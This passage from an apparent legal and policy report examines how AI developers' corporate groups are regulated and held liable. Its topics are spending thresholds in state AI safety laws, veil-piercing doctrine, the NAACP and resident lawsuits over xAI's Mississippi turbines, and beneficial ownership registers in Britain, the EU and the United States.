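Their sample statute would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than 1 billion dollars on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This would deal with new companies better than New York's test does, because it would immediately cover a start-up with no sales but a 2 billion dollar research budget.

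A group could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending, for example by giving four subsidiaries 400 million dollars each. The total would be 1.6 billion, but each subsidiary would stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one. Courts can pierce the corporate veil or combine the estates of bankrupt companies, labour law has a test for an "integrated enterprise", and banking law has tests for common control. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

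That reply is convincing for a crude scheme like this one. But the sample wording does not mention affiliates, so even a regulator who spotted the scheme might have to persuade a court to combine the four companies before applying the law to any of them. It would be simpler for the statute itself to add affiliates' spending together, as California and New York already do with revenue. A doctrine aimed at abuse may also fail to reach structures that nobody set up to avoid regulation. Meta and xAI, for example, had ordinary financial reasons for putting buildings and chips into separate entities.

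Combining the spending would show that a group is large enough to regulate, but the statute would still have to specify which of its companies must comply. There are several options:

- **The company that trained the model.** This is the present American approach, and it can miss a sister company that holds the weights.
- **The ultimate parent.** It can give orders to every subsidiary it controls, but it may be abroad, or be a foundation with few staff of its own.
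- **Every affiliate that trains, holds or deploys the model.** This would cover the sister company but not an independent landlord. The statute would need a definition of control that settled the joint venture case.

The third option seems the most promising because it follows the model through the group without imposing safety duties on affiliates that have nothing to do with AI. It could produce duplicate filings unless the group could name one company to report for all the companies covered. That company's filing should not release the others from their duties.

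Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a spending threshold would miss. They concede that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend investing in stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still pose risks of their own.

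California and New York combine the two approaches. Their laws cover a company once it trains one sufficiently large model, but some of its duties concern its wider conduct, such as how it secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wrote before either state's current law was final, thought such a hybrid could be a "sensible, intermediate step".

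### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could pre-empt these state laws, which means replacing or blocking them. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

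An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or conflicted with existing federal law, and Congress would have to pass a statute to pre-empt state laws more broadly. The White House has not changed its position. An official told Spangler in September 2026 that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

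In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that New York's Act would take effect on 1 January as planned. Developers that wait for the federal government to intervene therefore risk missing the registration deadline.

A bill that U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the summer of 2026 would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. If a group divides its research, weights and servers among several companies, the bill's effect would again depend on which company counted as the developer.

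The ownership disclosure in section 1428 could survive some federal challenges. If a court struck down one of the RAISE Act's safety duties, a severability clause would keep section 1428 in force. A federal statute that barred states from regulating frontier developers would probably remove it too, unless Congress made an exception. A narrower federal law on safety incidents would leave it in place. The Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's incident-reporting requirements, but it has no similar provision for the list of owners.

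## Whether courts can reach a parent company behind its subsidiary

AI safety statutes determine which company in a group must file reports and pay fines. People harmed by an AI company will mostly sue under older law, for negligence, nuisance or pollution. If the company at fault has little money, their compensation may depend on whether a court will make the parent company pay.

Limited liability protects a parent company just as it protects a person with a few shares. Suppose a parent gives a subsidiary $10 million to run an AI system, and the system causes $1 billion of harm. If the subsidiary has no insurance and no other creditors, the victims recover 1% of their losses, and the parent loses only its $10 million.

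Limited liability can also make the parent less careful. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of causing 1 billion dollars of harm, but the parent can lose only the 10 million dollars it has invested in the subsidiary. The expected harm is 10 million dollars, so a safety measure that costs 1 million and removes the risk is well worth buying. But the parent's own expected loss is only 100,000 dollars, so it would save money by skipping the measure. Steven Shavell described this incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay what a court orders.

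American courts have two main ways to make a parent company pay. They can pierce the corporate veil and charge the subsidiary's debts to the parent, or they can hold the parent directly liable for its own actions.

### When courts pierce the veil

The test varies by state, but most courts ask whether the parent and subsidiary were so entangled that they were not really separate, and whether treating them as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Owning all of a subsidiary's shares and choosing its directors is not enough, because nearly every parent does both.

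In *GreenHunter Energy v. Western Ecosystems Technology* (2014), Wyoming's Supreme Court made a parent pay its wholly owned LLC's unpaid consulting bill. The LLC had almost no money of its own. The parent gave it cash to pay the bills the parent chose, and the same people worked for both. Wyoming's legislature has since narrowed the test for piercing the veil. Courts there may now consider only fraud, inadequate capital, failure to follow legally required formalities, and the intermingling of assets and business. They may not count a parent's ordinary influence over its LLC.

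Three law professors have counted how often claimants succeed in piercing the corporate veil. Robert Thompson read about 1,600 decisions for *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) covers only cases in which the shareholder was a parent company. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) uses the largest sample, with cases going back to the seventeenth century.

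| Study | Decisions | Share in which the court pierced the veil |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | About 1,600, up to 1985 | 40% |
| Matheson | Several hundred between 1990 and 2008, all about parents and subsidiaries | 21% |
| Oh | 2,908, from 1658 to 2006 | 49% |

The three studies cover different periods and use different case classifications, so the type of shareholder may not fully explain the gap between Matheson's 21% and the other figures. Thompson's comparison is more reliable because it uses a single sample. Courts pierced the veil in 37% of his cases against corporate shareholders and 43% of those against individuals. He found no case in which a court made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay its debts.

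Courts hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries less often than they hold individual shareholders liable for their companies, which is the reverse of what economic theory would suggest. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985) that limited liability mainly helps people invest in many companies without having to monitor each one. A parent with a wholly owned subsidiary needs that protection less, and the parent's own shareholders keep their limited liability even if the parent has to pay. One likely explanation for the difference is that corporate groups have lawyers and accountants who keep each company's records and bank accounts separate.

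Thompson also found that claimants succeeded less often in tort cases (31%) than in contract cases (42%). This was surprising because a lender can ask for a guarantee before dealing with a thinly funded company, while an accident victim cannot. Oh found the opposite in his larger sample after separating out fraud claims, which had the highest success rate. Deception also mattered in Thompson's cases, where courts pierced the veil in 92% of decisions that found misrepresentation and 73% of those that found inadequate capital.

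These rates come from published decisions, so they don't give the probability that a new claimant would win. Suppose that 100 people have veil-piercing claims. The parent settles the 30 strongest, the claimants abandon the 50 weakest, and a court decides the other 20 and pierces the veil in half of them. A researcher who reads the decisions would report a success rate of 50%, although 40 of the 100 claimants got money from the parent. A different mix of settlements could produce the same 50%. The published decisions also omit victims who never sued because they expected the subsidiary to have no assets. Percentages linked to particular factors may also mislead, because a judge who has already decided to pierce the veil has a reason to emphasise the facts that justify it.

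### When the parent ran the activity itself

The leading American case on direct liability is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that contaminated soil and groundwater. A subsidiary of CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. Under the federal Superfund law, the "operator" of a polluting site must pay to clean it up.

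The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that controlling the subsidiary did not in itself make CPC an operator. CPC would be directly liable only if it had run the plant, and in particular had managed, directed or conducted operations related to pollution, including decisions about complying with environmental rules.

This distinction is hard to apply when the same people work for both companies. The Court presumed that someone with posts at both acts for the subsidiary when handling the subsidiary's business. A claimant can overcome the presumption with evidence that the person was acting for the parent, or can point to an employee of the parent who ran the plant without holding a post at the subsidiary. CPC's director of environmental affairs seemed to be such an employee, so the Court sent the case back for further examination of his role. In 2001 the trial court ruled for CPC, finding that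 he had not done enough to make it an operator.

*Bestfoods* interpreted one pollution statute, but state courts use similar reasoning in negligence cases. *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) arose from a fire that killed two workers at an Illinois refinery. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget strategy on its subsidiary, directed how the subsidiary carried it out without regard for the subsidiary's interests, and could have foreseen the injury, but not merely for setting a tight budget.

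Direct liability may suit AI cases better than veil piercing, because a group's leaders often make the important safety decisions. If a parent's executives ordered a subsidiary to release a model before its staff had finished testing it, victims could sue the parent for that order, even if the subsidiary had plenty of capital and kept proper records. They would need emails, minutes or witnesses to prove who gave the order. If the executives also held posts at the subsidiary, the parent could still rely on the *Bestfoods* presumption that they were acting for the subsidiary.

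### Whether companies make themselves judgment-proof

Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that the American liability system was failing because companies could easily put their assets out of victims' reach. A company can borrow against everything it owns, so that its lenders are paid before any victim. It can put valuable assets in one subsidiary and dangerous work in another, sell its future income to an SPV, or move property abroad. LoPucki thought computers were making all these arrangements cheaper to run.

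James White replied to LoPucki in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998). He examined the accounts of public companies and found no general move towards the structures LoPucki described. Large companies have good reasons to avoid them. Their lenders and suppliers may refuse to deal with an empty subsidiary, separate companies are inconvenient to run, and insurance is often a simpler way to handle the risk of a lawsuit.

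White's evidence is better at showing that whole groups stay solvent than that each company within them does. A group would look able to pay in its consolidated accounts even if it held 10 billion dollars in one subsidiary and did all its hazardous work in another.

Studies of hazardous industries give LoPucki more support. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Pat Akey and Ian Appel used *Bestfoods* as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Before the ruling, parents in some parts of the country were more exposed to their subsidiaries' clean-up costs than parents elsewhere, so they gained more protection from it. Toxic emissions from their subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% relative to the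 comparison group, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control.

Akey and Appel's result suggests that LoPucki and White were both partly right. The companies in the study already had subsidiaries, mostly for ordinary reasons, and became somewhat less careful once the ruling gave parent companies better protection. They did not need to empty their subsidiaries or rearrange their assets first. AI developers also have subsidiaries for ordinary reasons, so similar protection could make them less careful even if they never planned to avoid liability.

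A creditor with bargaining power can protect itself with a guarantee, as Valor did for xAI's chip leases, but people living next to a power plant or harmed by a model have no chance to negotiate one.

### The case for making shareholders pay

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical solution in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not pay the victims of its wrongs, its shareholders would have to cover the shortfall in proportion to their holdings. In the example above, the shortfall is 990 million dollars. A sole parent would owe all of it, while an investor with 0.1% of the shares would owe 990,000 dollars. Because nobody would owe more than a proportionate share, the proposal avoided a standard objection to unlimited liability, that investors would have to worry about how rich the other shareholders were. Share prices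 would also fall when a company took dangerous risks, which would give its managers a reason to avoid them.

Joseph Grundfest objected in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that financial markets would defeat unlimited shareholder liability. Investors with assets to lose would sell shares in risky companies to people whom American courts could not reach, or would switch to investments that gave similar profits without making them shareholders. Janet Cooper Alexander argued in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992) that a state court may have no authority over thousands of shareholders in other states and countries whose only link to the case is owning shares. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that enforcement would be imperfect but still useful, and that federal legislation could solve much of the jurisdictional problem.

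These objections are persuasive for a listed company but much weaker for a wholly owned subsidiary, whose shares nobody trades and whose only shareholder a claimant can usually find. A law that made parents pay for the torts of their wholly owned subsidiaries would therefore achieve much of what Hansmann and Kraakman wanted without disturbing the stock market. Corporate groups might respond by moving dangerous work to independent contractors, or by selling part of a subsidiary to outsiders.

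Proportional liability also depends on an owner's economic interest rather than its power to make decisions. Person P, the fund manager in the earlier example who controlled developer D with an economic interest of 0.36%, would owe only about 3.6 million dollars of a 990 million dollar shortfall, even if the rule extended to partnerships. Amazon, which has no general vote at Anthropic, would have to cover 14.6% of any shortfall there. When control and economic interest are separated like this, proportional liability is better at finding money to cover the shortfall, but direct liability is better at reaching the people who made the harmful decision.

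### The lawsuits over xAI's turbines

Two pending lawsuits in Mississippi show how these rules apply to an AI developer. They concern a gas-fired power plant in Southaven that supplies xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, across the state line in Memphis. Civil rights groups object to the plant's air pollution, and neighbours object to its noise.

xAI had already used another company's name for its first Memphis data centre. When it sought a permit for gas turbines there, the application was in the name of CTC Property LLC, as a 2025 letter of objection, the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America's *Comment re* (2025), records. CTC Property also applied for the site's water recycling permit, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025). The local press referred to the holder of the turbine permit as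 xAI Operations LLC, so a resident might have come across three company names for one project.

The company names confused the project's opponents only briefly. The Foundation's letter linked CTC Property to the Colossus data centre in its first line. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 lawyers for the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, sent xAI the 60-day notice required before most private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act. An anonymous online timeline, *Primary documents*, lists CTC Property, the related CTC Holding LLC and Elon Musk as other recipients. The county approved 15 permanent turbines in July. The NAACP appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one in December, according to the Tri-State Defender. The board did not reject the appeal for naming the wrong company.

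In Southaven, the subsidiary was MZX Tech LLC, which the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes as a Wyoming company wholly owned by xAI. MZX Tech bought the site in July 2025 and owns the plant, where the two companies had installed 27 turbines by December. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they were on trailers and would stay for less than a year.

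The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued both xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. They estimate that the 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. They want the court to stop the companies from running the plant without permits, require pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost about $45 million.

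The NAACP's case against xAI relies on direct liability. The NAACP accuses xAI of "managing, directing, or conducting operations and decision-making related to pollution", wording that closely follows the test in *Bestfoods*. Its main evidence concerns Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations. In July 2025 Mayo wrote to the regulator as a representative of xAI about plans to build power generation at "our property in DeSoto County", and the regulator addressed its reply to him at xAI.

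Mayo could also sign documents for MZX Tech, so xAI might invoke the presumption that he was acting for the subsidiary. That argument is difficult to make because he wrote the letters in xAI's name. xAI has also cited the regulator's reply in its defence, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the plant was purely MZX Tech's business. The Clean Air Act's rules for new pollution sources define an operator to include anyone who "controls, or supervises" the source, which is broader than the word "operator" on its own. The NAACP therefore seems to have a stronger case for direct liability than the government had against CPC.

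xAI asked the court to dismiss the case in June. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, as Lin reported in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. It also argued that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources of pollution and that private lawsuits under the Act were unconstitutional. None of these reported arguments depends on the separation between xAI and MZX Tech.

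The federal government intervened on the same day. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Department of Justice argued that only the executive branch may decide whether to seek penalties that go to the US Treasury, and that closing the plant would threaten AI work that supports the military. According to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the United States had never intervened in a private citizens' suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency joined the request in July. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) described this as correcting an apparent mistake in the original motion.

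The government appealed in September, before Judge Debra Brown had ruled, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. Brown called the appeal premature, and the appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 19 October she decided that the government could take part in the lawsuit but could not end it. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act would give the government that power.

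On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, as Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that no permit was needed, but that view did not bind the court. She rejected the constitutional argument because citizens who sue under the Act seek to redress harm to themselves and do not exercise the government's power. The case can proceed, but she has not yet decided whether xAI or MZX Tech broke the law.

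### Trying to reach SpaceX

The plant's neighbours filed their own lawsuit in June 2026 against xAI, MZX Tech and SpaceX, which had bought xAI four months earlier. Musk is not a defendant. Miner, Barnhill & Galland's *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech*, a summary by one of the law firms that brought the case, describes round-the-clock noise and vibration from a site that had grown from three turbines to 57 in less than a year. The residents are suing for nuisance and negligence, and want the court to order the noise reduced. They also want compensation for distress and lost property value, and a share of the defendants' profits, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI, Spacex Hit With Class Action Over Data Center ‘Nuisance’* (2026).

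SpaceX asked the court in July to remove it from the case. MLex's *SpaceX argues it doesn't belong in Mississippi lawsuit over noise* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it neither owns nor operates the plant, and that parent companies are not responsible for the conduct of legally separate subsidiaries. SpaceX also argued that the residents had not shown "sufficient contacts", the usual test of whether a court has authority over an out-of-state company. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

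The residents have a harder task against SpaceX than the NAACP has against xAI. SpaceX did not own xAI when the first turbines arrived in August 2025, but it did while the number of turbines roughly doubled in 2026. To win on direct liability, the residents would need evidence that SpaceX's own staff made decisions about the plant. Piercing the veil would require them to overcome the separation between MZX Tech and xAI, and then the separation between xAI and SpaceX. Wyoming's narrow test would probably apply to MZX Tech.

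The Mississippi residents suing xAI and SpaceX may not need SpaceX's money. Tolomia (2026), in *Mississippi residents sued xAI and SpaceX over noise*, put the proposed class at more than 10,000 people. If 10,000 residents won $20,000 each, the total would be $200 million. MZX Tech owns a power plant, but its accounts are not public, so nobody outside the group can tell whether it could pay that much. xAI has a far larger business. Having SpaceX in the case would matter most if the group moved xAI's valuable assets elsewhere before a judgment.

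Layered ownership has done little to obstruct the plaintiffs so far. They identified MZX Tech, connected it to xAI and sued both companies, and the residents also sued SpaceX. The regulator's exemption and the Justice Department's intervention have hindered the NAACP much more than the use of a subsidiary has. The layers have given SpaceX a serious argument for being dismissed from the residents' case, but that argument depends on the ordinary rule of limited liability, not on secrecy about who owns the plant.

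A power plant is also an easier target for legal action than most AI systems. Neighbours can see and hear it, aircraft can photograph the turbines, and the owner needs permits, which create a record of correspondence. An order against MZX Tech alone would be enough to shut the plant down, because that company owns the site. People harmed by an AI model might have none of these advantages, since its owner could run copies on several companies' servers and the emails about its release might never leave the corporate group.

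## Registers of beneficial owners in Britain, the European Union and the United States

The groups suing xAI could tie it to its Mississippi subsidiary partly because the company had written to a regulator about the site. Many owners write no such letters, so governments have set up registers of beneficial owners, in which a company tells an official body who ultimately owns or controls it. A register's usefulness depends on which companies must file, what test they use to identify owners, whether anyone checks the answers and who may read them.

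### The international standard

Most of these registers exist because of FATF's Recommendation 24, which covers companies and other legal persons. A country could once comply by relying on companies' own records or banks' customer files. Since FATF tightened the rule in March 2022, companies must find out who their beneficial owners are, and a public body must hold the information unless the country has another way of getting it just as efficiently.

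Information on beneficial owners has to be adequate (enough to identify the person and how they exercise control), accurate (checked against reliable documents or data) and up to date. FATF suggests a month as a reasonable time for recording a change. Countries may set their own ownership threshold, up to 25%.

Under the FATF standard, a company identifying its beneficial owners looks first for people with a controlling ownership interest, then for people who exercise control in some other way. If it finds neither, it records a senior manager. The standard does not require a country to open its register to the public, and Britain, the EU and the United States have made different choices about public access.

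| | Britain | EU, from July 2027 | United States, as first enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The company | The company or other entity | The company |
| Ownership test | More than 25% of shares or votes | 25% or more of shares, votes or other ownership interest | 25% or more of ownership interests |
| Control test | Power over most board seats, or significant influence or control | Majority of votes, board appointments, vetoes or other means | Substantial control, which includes senior officers |
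| Who checks | The registrar, with identity checks since November 2025 | The national register, helped by banks that report discrepancies | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Who may look | Anyone, free | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest | Certain authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |
| Knowingly false filing | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Each member state sets the penalty | Up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, plus $500 a day in civil penalties |

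### Britain's register of people with significant control

Britain opened its register in 2016. A person has "significant control" of a company if he or she meets any one of five conditions:

- holding more than 25% of the shares
- holding more than 25% of the votes
- having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board
- having the right to exercise significant influence or control over the company, or exercising it in fact
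- having that kind of influence over a trust or firm that itself meets one of the other conditions.

Anyone can look up the person's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and type of control. Home addresses stay private, and people at serious risk of violence can apply to have their details withheld.

The British test for indirect holdings is whether a person has a majority stake, or equivalent control, at every link in the chain. It works well for the hypothetical developer D. If D and the companies above it were British, D's entry would name the holding company, and the holding company's entry would lead to the fund manager P, whose economic interest in D is only 0.36%. The passive investor who supplied 70% of the fund's money would not appear, because being a limited partner does not in itself count as significant control. S, who split a 28.2% stake among six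 vehicles, would have to appear if S held a majority of each.

The majority rule may also leave a company with nobody to name. Suppose two people each own half of a foreign holding company, which owns all of D. Neither has a majority, so D might name neither of them unless they have agreed to act together or one of them dominates in practice. If the holding company were British, both would appear on its entry, because each owns more than 25% of it.

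Two kinds of AI developer would file uninformative entries without breaking any rule. A British subsidiary of a company listed on a major American exchange can usually name only the listed parent, even if one person controls the parent's votes. A British subsidiary of OpenAI could probably state truthfully that it had no person with significant control, because no individual controls the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

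### False and missing entries

For about the first eight years of the British register, Companies House, the agency that registers companies, had little power to question the information it received. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found that the register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two. More than 335,000 companies had declared that they had no beneficial owner, and about 10,000 had named a foreign company as their beneficial owner, which the rules often forbid.

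These figures do not measure fraud. Many of the owners listed as infants were probably adults whose companies had mistyped a date, and a company with five equal shareholders can correctly report that nobody owns more than 25%. Global Witness's tests also could not detect a false but plausible filing, such as one that named a real adult nominee as the owner.

The authorities were slow to punish false filings. The first person convicted of making one was the businessman Kevin Brewer, in 2018. He had registered companies in the names of politicians, including the minister Vince Cable, to show how easy it was, and had told them what he had done. He had to pay about 12,000 pounds in fines and costs.

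The evidence is better for a second British register, which also matters more for data centres. Since August 2022, foreign entities that own land in Britain have had to identify their beneficial owners, and a regulated British firm must verify the information. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found that essential information about the owners was still missing or closed to the public for about 109,000 of 152,000 properties, or roughly 71%. Much of the gap was due to trusts, whose details the law had allowed owners to file but had kept off the public register. Most of the names were therefore missing because of how the law was designed, not because companies ignored it.

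Registering beneficial owners seems to have changed behaviour in one case. In 2017 Britain extended its rules to Scottish limited partnerships, which were popular with money launderers. Global Witness found that by the end of that year the rate at which new partnerships were registered had fallen about 80% from its 2015 peak. Some of the users may have moved to another kind of entity.

### Identity checks since 2025

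The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House, previously a filing office, some of the powers of a regulator. Since March 2024 it has been able to query suspicious filings, reject them and remove false information. It can also impose civil penalties of up to £10,000.

On 18 November 2025, identity checks became compulsory for new directors and new people with significant control. Both can prove who they are through a government website, usually with a passport or driving licence and a photograph of their face, or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. Existing directors and controllers had a transition year, which ended last month.

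These checks should stop companies from listing infants as owners or borrowing politicians' names. They are much weaker against nominees, because they confirm that the named person exists but not that the person is the real owner. The Auckland cook who fronted for the arms shipment in *Global Shell Games* was a real person who had agreed to be a director, so she could have passed. The checks do make nominees easier to find and prosecute, which may raise the price of hiring one.

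### The Sovim judgment

The European Union required its members to set up registers in 2015. At first, outsiders had to show a legitimate interest to see an entry. The EU removed that condition in 2018 and gave the public access to each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake.

In February 2021 Le Monde and its partners published OpenLux, an investigation based on a copy they had made of Luxembourg's whole public register. The copy let them search by person, which the official website did not allow, so they could find every Luxembourg company in which a politician or suspected criminal was a declared owner.

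Two challenges to the Luxembourg register reached the EU's Court of Justice, one from a company called Sovim and one from a businessman, WM. WM argued that publicity exposed him to kidnapping and violence because he often travelled to unstable countries. The court ruled on both challenges on 22 November 2022 and struck down the general public's right of access.

The court found that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, because anyone could work out a person's wealth and investments, and could keep and spread the data after copying it. It accepted that preventing money laundering was important enough to justify even a serious interference, but was not persuaded that this one was strictly necessary. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving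 everyone access.

The judges accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in ownership information, as do people who may do business with a company. But Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days of the ruling, and journalists lost access too.

The privacy argument is stronger for the owner of a small family company than for someone who controls an AI developer. The court was judging a rule that covered both, and its reasoning does not rule out a narrower law with a different purpose. A government that wanted to publish the names of people who control frontier developers would have to show that publication was necessary for safety and that disclosure to a regulator would not be enough.

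### European rules from 2027

The EU replaced the invalid rule with a new directive in 2024. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put its provisions on access into national law. Journalists, academics and civil society groups whose work is connected with preventing money laundering qualify for access without having to show an interest in any particular company. The register normally has 12 working days to decide on a request, and successful applicants keep access for three years. Registers must not reveal to owners which journalists or campaigners have looked them up.

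Someone investigating AI safety may not fit these categories. A reporter tracing a developer's hidden investors could plausibly link the work to financial crime, but a researcher studying who controls model releases would find that harder. The public authorities with direct access mostly deal with financial crime, tax and sanctions, so an AI regulator might not have it.

A separate regulation applies from 10 July 2027 and gives the whole EU a single test. The ownership threshold changes from more than 25% to 25% or more, and the Commission can lower it to 15% for higher-risk types of company. To calculate indirect ownership, companies multiply the stakes along each chain and add the results. They must also look for control through votes, board appointments, vetoes, nominees or family ties.

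The EU would probably identify more people behind developer D than Britain would, because it uses both methods. P would appear because of control, and the passive investor with 70% of the fund would appear because that stake amounts to 25.2% of D. The two equal owners of the foreign joint holding company would each count as owning 50%. If a company still found no beneficial owner, as an OpenAI subsidiary might, it would have to name its senior managers and explain why it had found none.

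The regulation also requires companies from outside the EU to register their beneficial owners if they buy land in a member state or win certain public contracts there. An American SPV that bought a data centre site in Ireland would have to file, even though it had no duty to do so at home.

### The Corporate Transparency Act and its exemptions

Before 2021 the United States had no national register. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that deals with money laundering, put the Act into effect with *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022). From 1 January 2024, companies had to report their beneficial owners and, if they were newly formed, the people who filed the papers to create them.

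The control test covered anyone with "substantial control", including senior officers and people who could direct important decisions, so both P and D's chief executive would have met it. The public could not see the reports. The U.S. Department of the Treasury listed five categories of authorised recipients, including American and foreign law enforcement agencies.

But the Act contained 23 exemptions, because Congress was aiming at small, anonymous companies that no other regulator watched. Five of them would have removed most of a major AI laboratory from the register:

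- **Large operating companies**, with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than 5 million dollars in American sales and a physical office there.
- **Listed companies**, which already report to the SEC.
- **Tax-exempt charities**, which the tax authority oversees.
- **Subsidiaries** that certain exempt entities wholly own or control.
- **Pooled investment vehicles** run by a bank, a registered investment adviser or certain other regulated firms, if the adviser has disclosed them to the SEC.

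OpenAI and xAI would have been exempt as large operating companies, and so would Anthropic before its listing. The OpenAI Foundation would have been exempt as a charity. MZX Tech, which owns the Southaven power plant, and Laidley, the company behind Meta's application for power in Louisiana, would have been exempt as subsidiaries. The Act did not cover traditional trusts, because they are not created by filing a document with a state.

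The Act would have been more useful for start-ups without sales and for investment vehicles. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would have had to file, since it could not meet the revenue condition for exemption. So would many of the SPVs that hold shares in private AI companies, if their organisers were not regulated advisers. Subsidiaries of investment funds did not share their parents' exemption, so Beignet Investor, which holds the outside investors' 80% of the Hyperion venture, might have had to report. But the 25% test would have applied to ownership of each vehicle, not of the developer. FinCEN would have learned who ran an SPV with 1% of an AI company, but not that the SPV held those shares.

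### From court challenges to repeal by rule

Small-business groups challenged the Act before most companies had filed. In March 2024 a federal court in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass it, but the order protected only the plaintiffs. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide. A second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule nationwide on 7 January 2025. The Supreme Court put the first Texas order on hold later that month, and the second judge's suspension ended on 18 February.

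Less than two weeks later, on 2 March, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on 26 March, removed their duty to report. It relied on a clause that lets the Treasury Secretary exempt any "entity or class of entities" whose reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing, as the clause requires.

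The Treasury made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and they do not have to name any owner who is a "US person". Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number of companies covered at about 20,000, down from about 32 million.

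The Act itself is still law. In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama decision, holding that the Act was within Congress's power to regulate commerce and did not, on its face, violate the ban on unreasonable searches, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general supported them, arguing that regulating corporations is the states' job. The petition was still pending in late August.

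The change may therefore not be permanent. Weissinger and McClanahan (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, point out that a later administration could restore the duty to report without a new law. If the Supreme Court struck down the Act, only Congress could restore the duty, and it might have to pass a narrower law.

### The Treasury's reasons and the critics' reply

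The Treasury's main reason was cost. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would cost 21.7 billion dollars in labour in the first year, or about 680 dollars for each of 32 million companies, most of them small and honest. In the final rule, the Treasury concedes that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden", as quoted in Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026).

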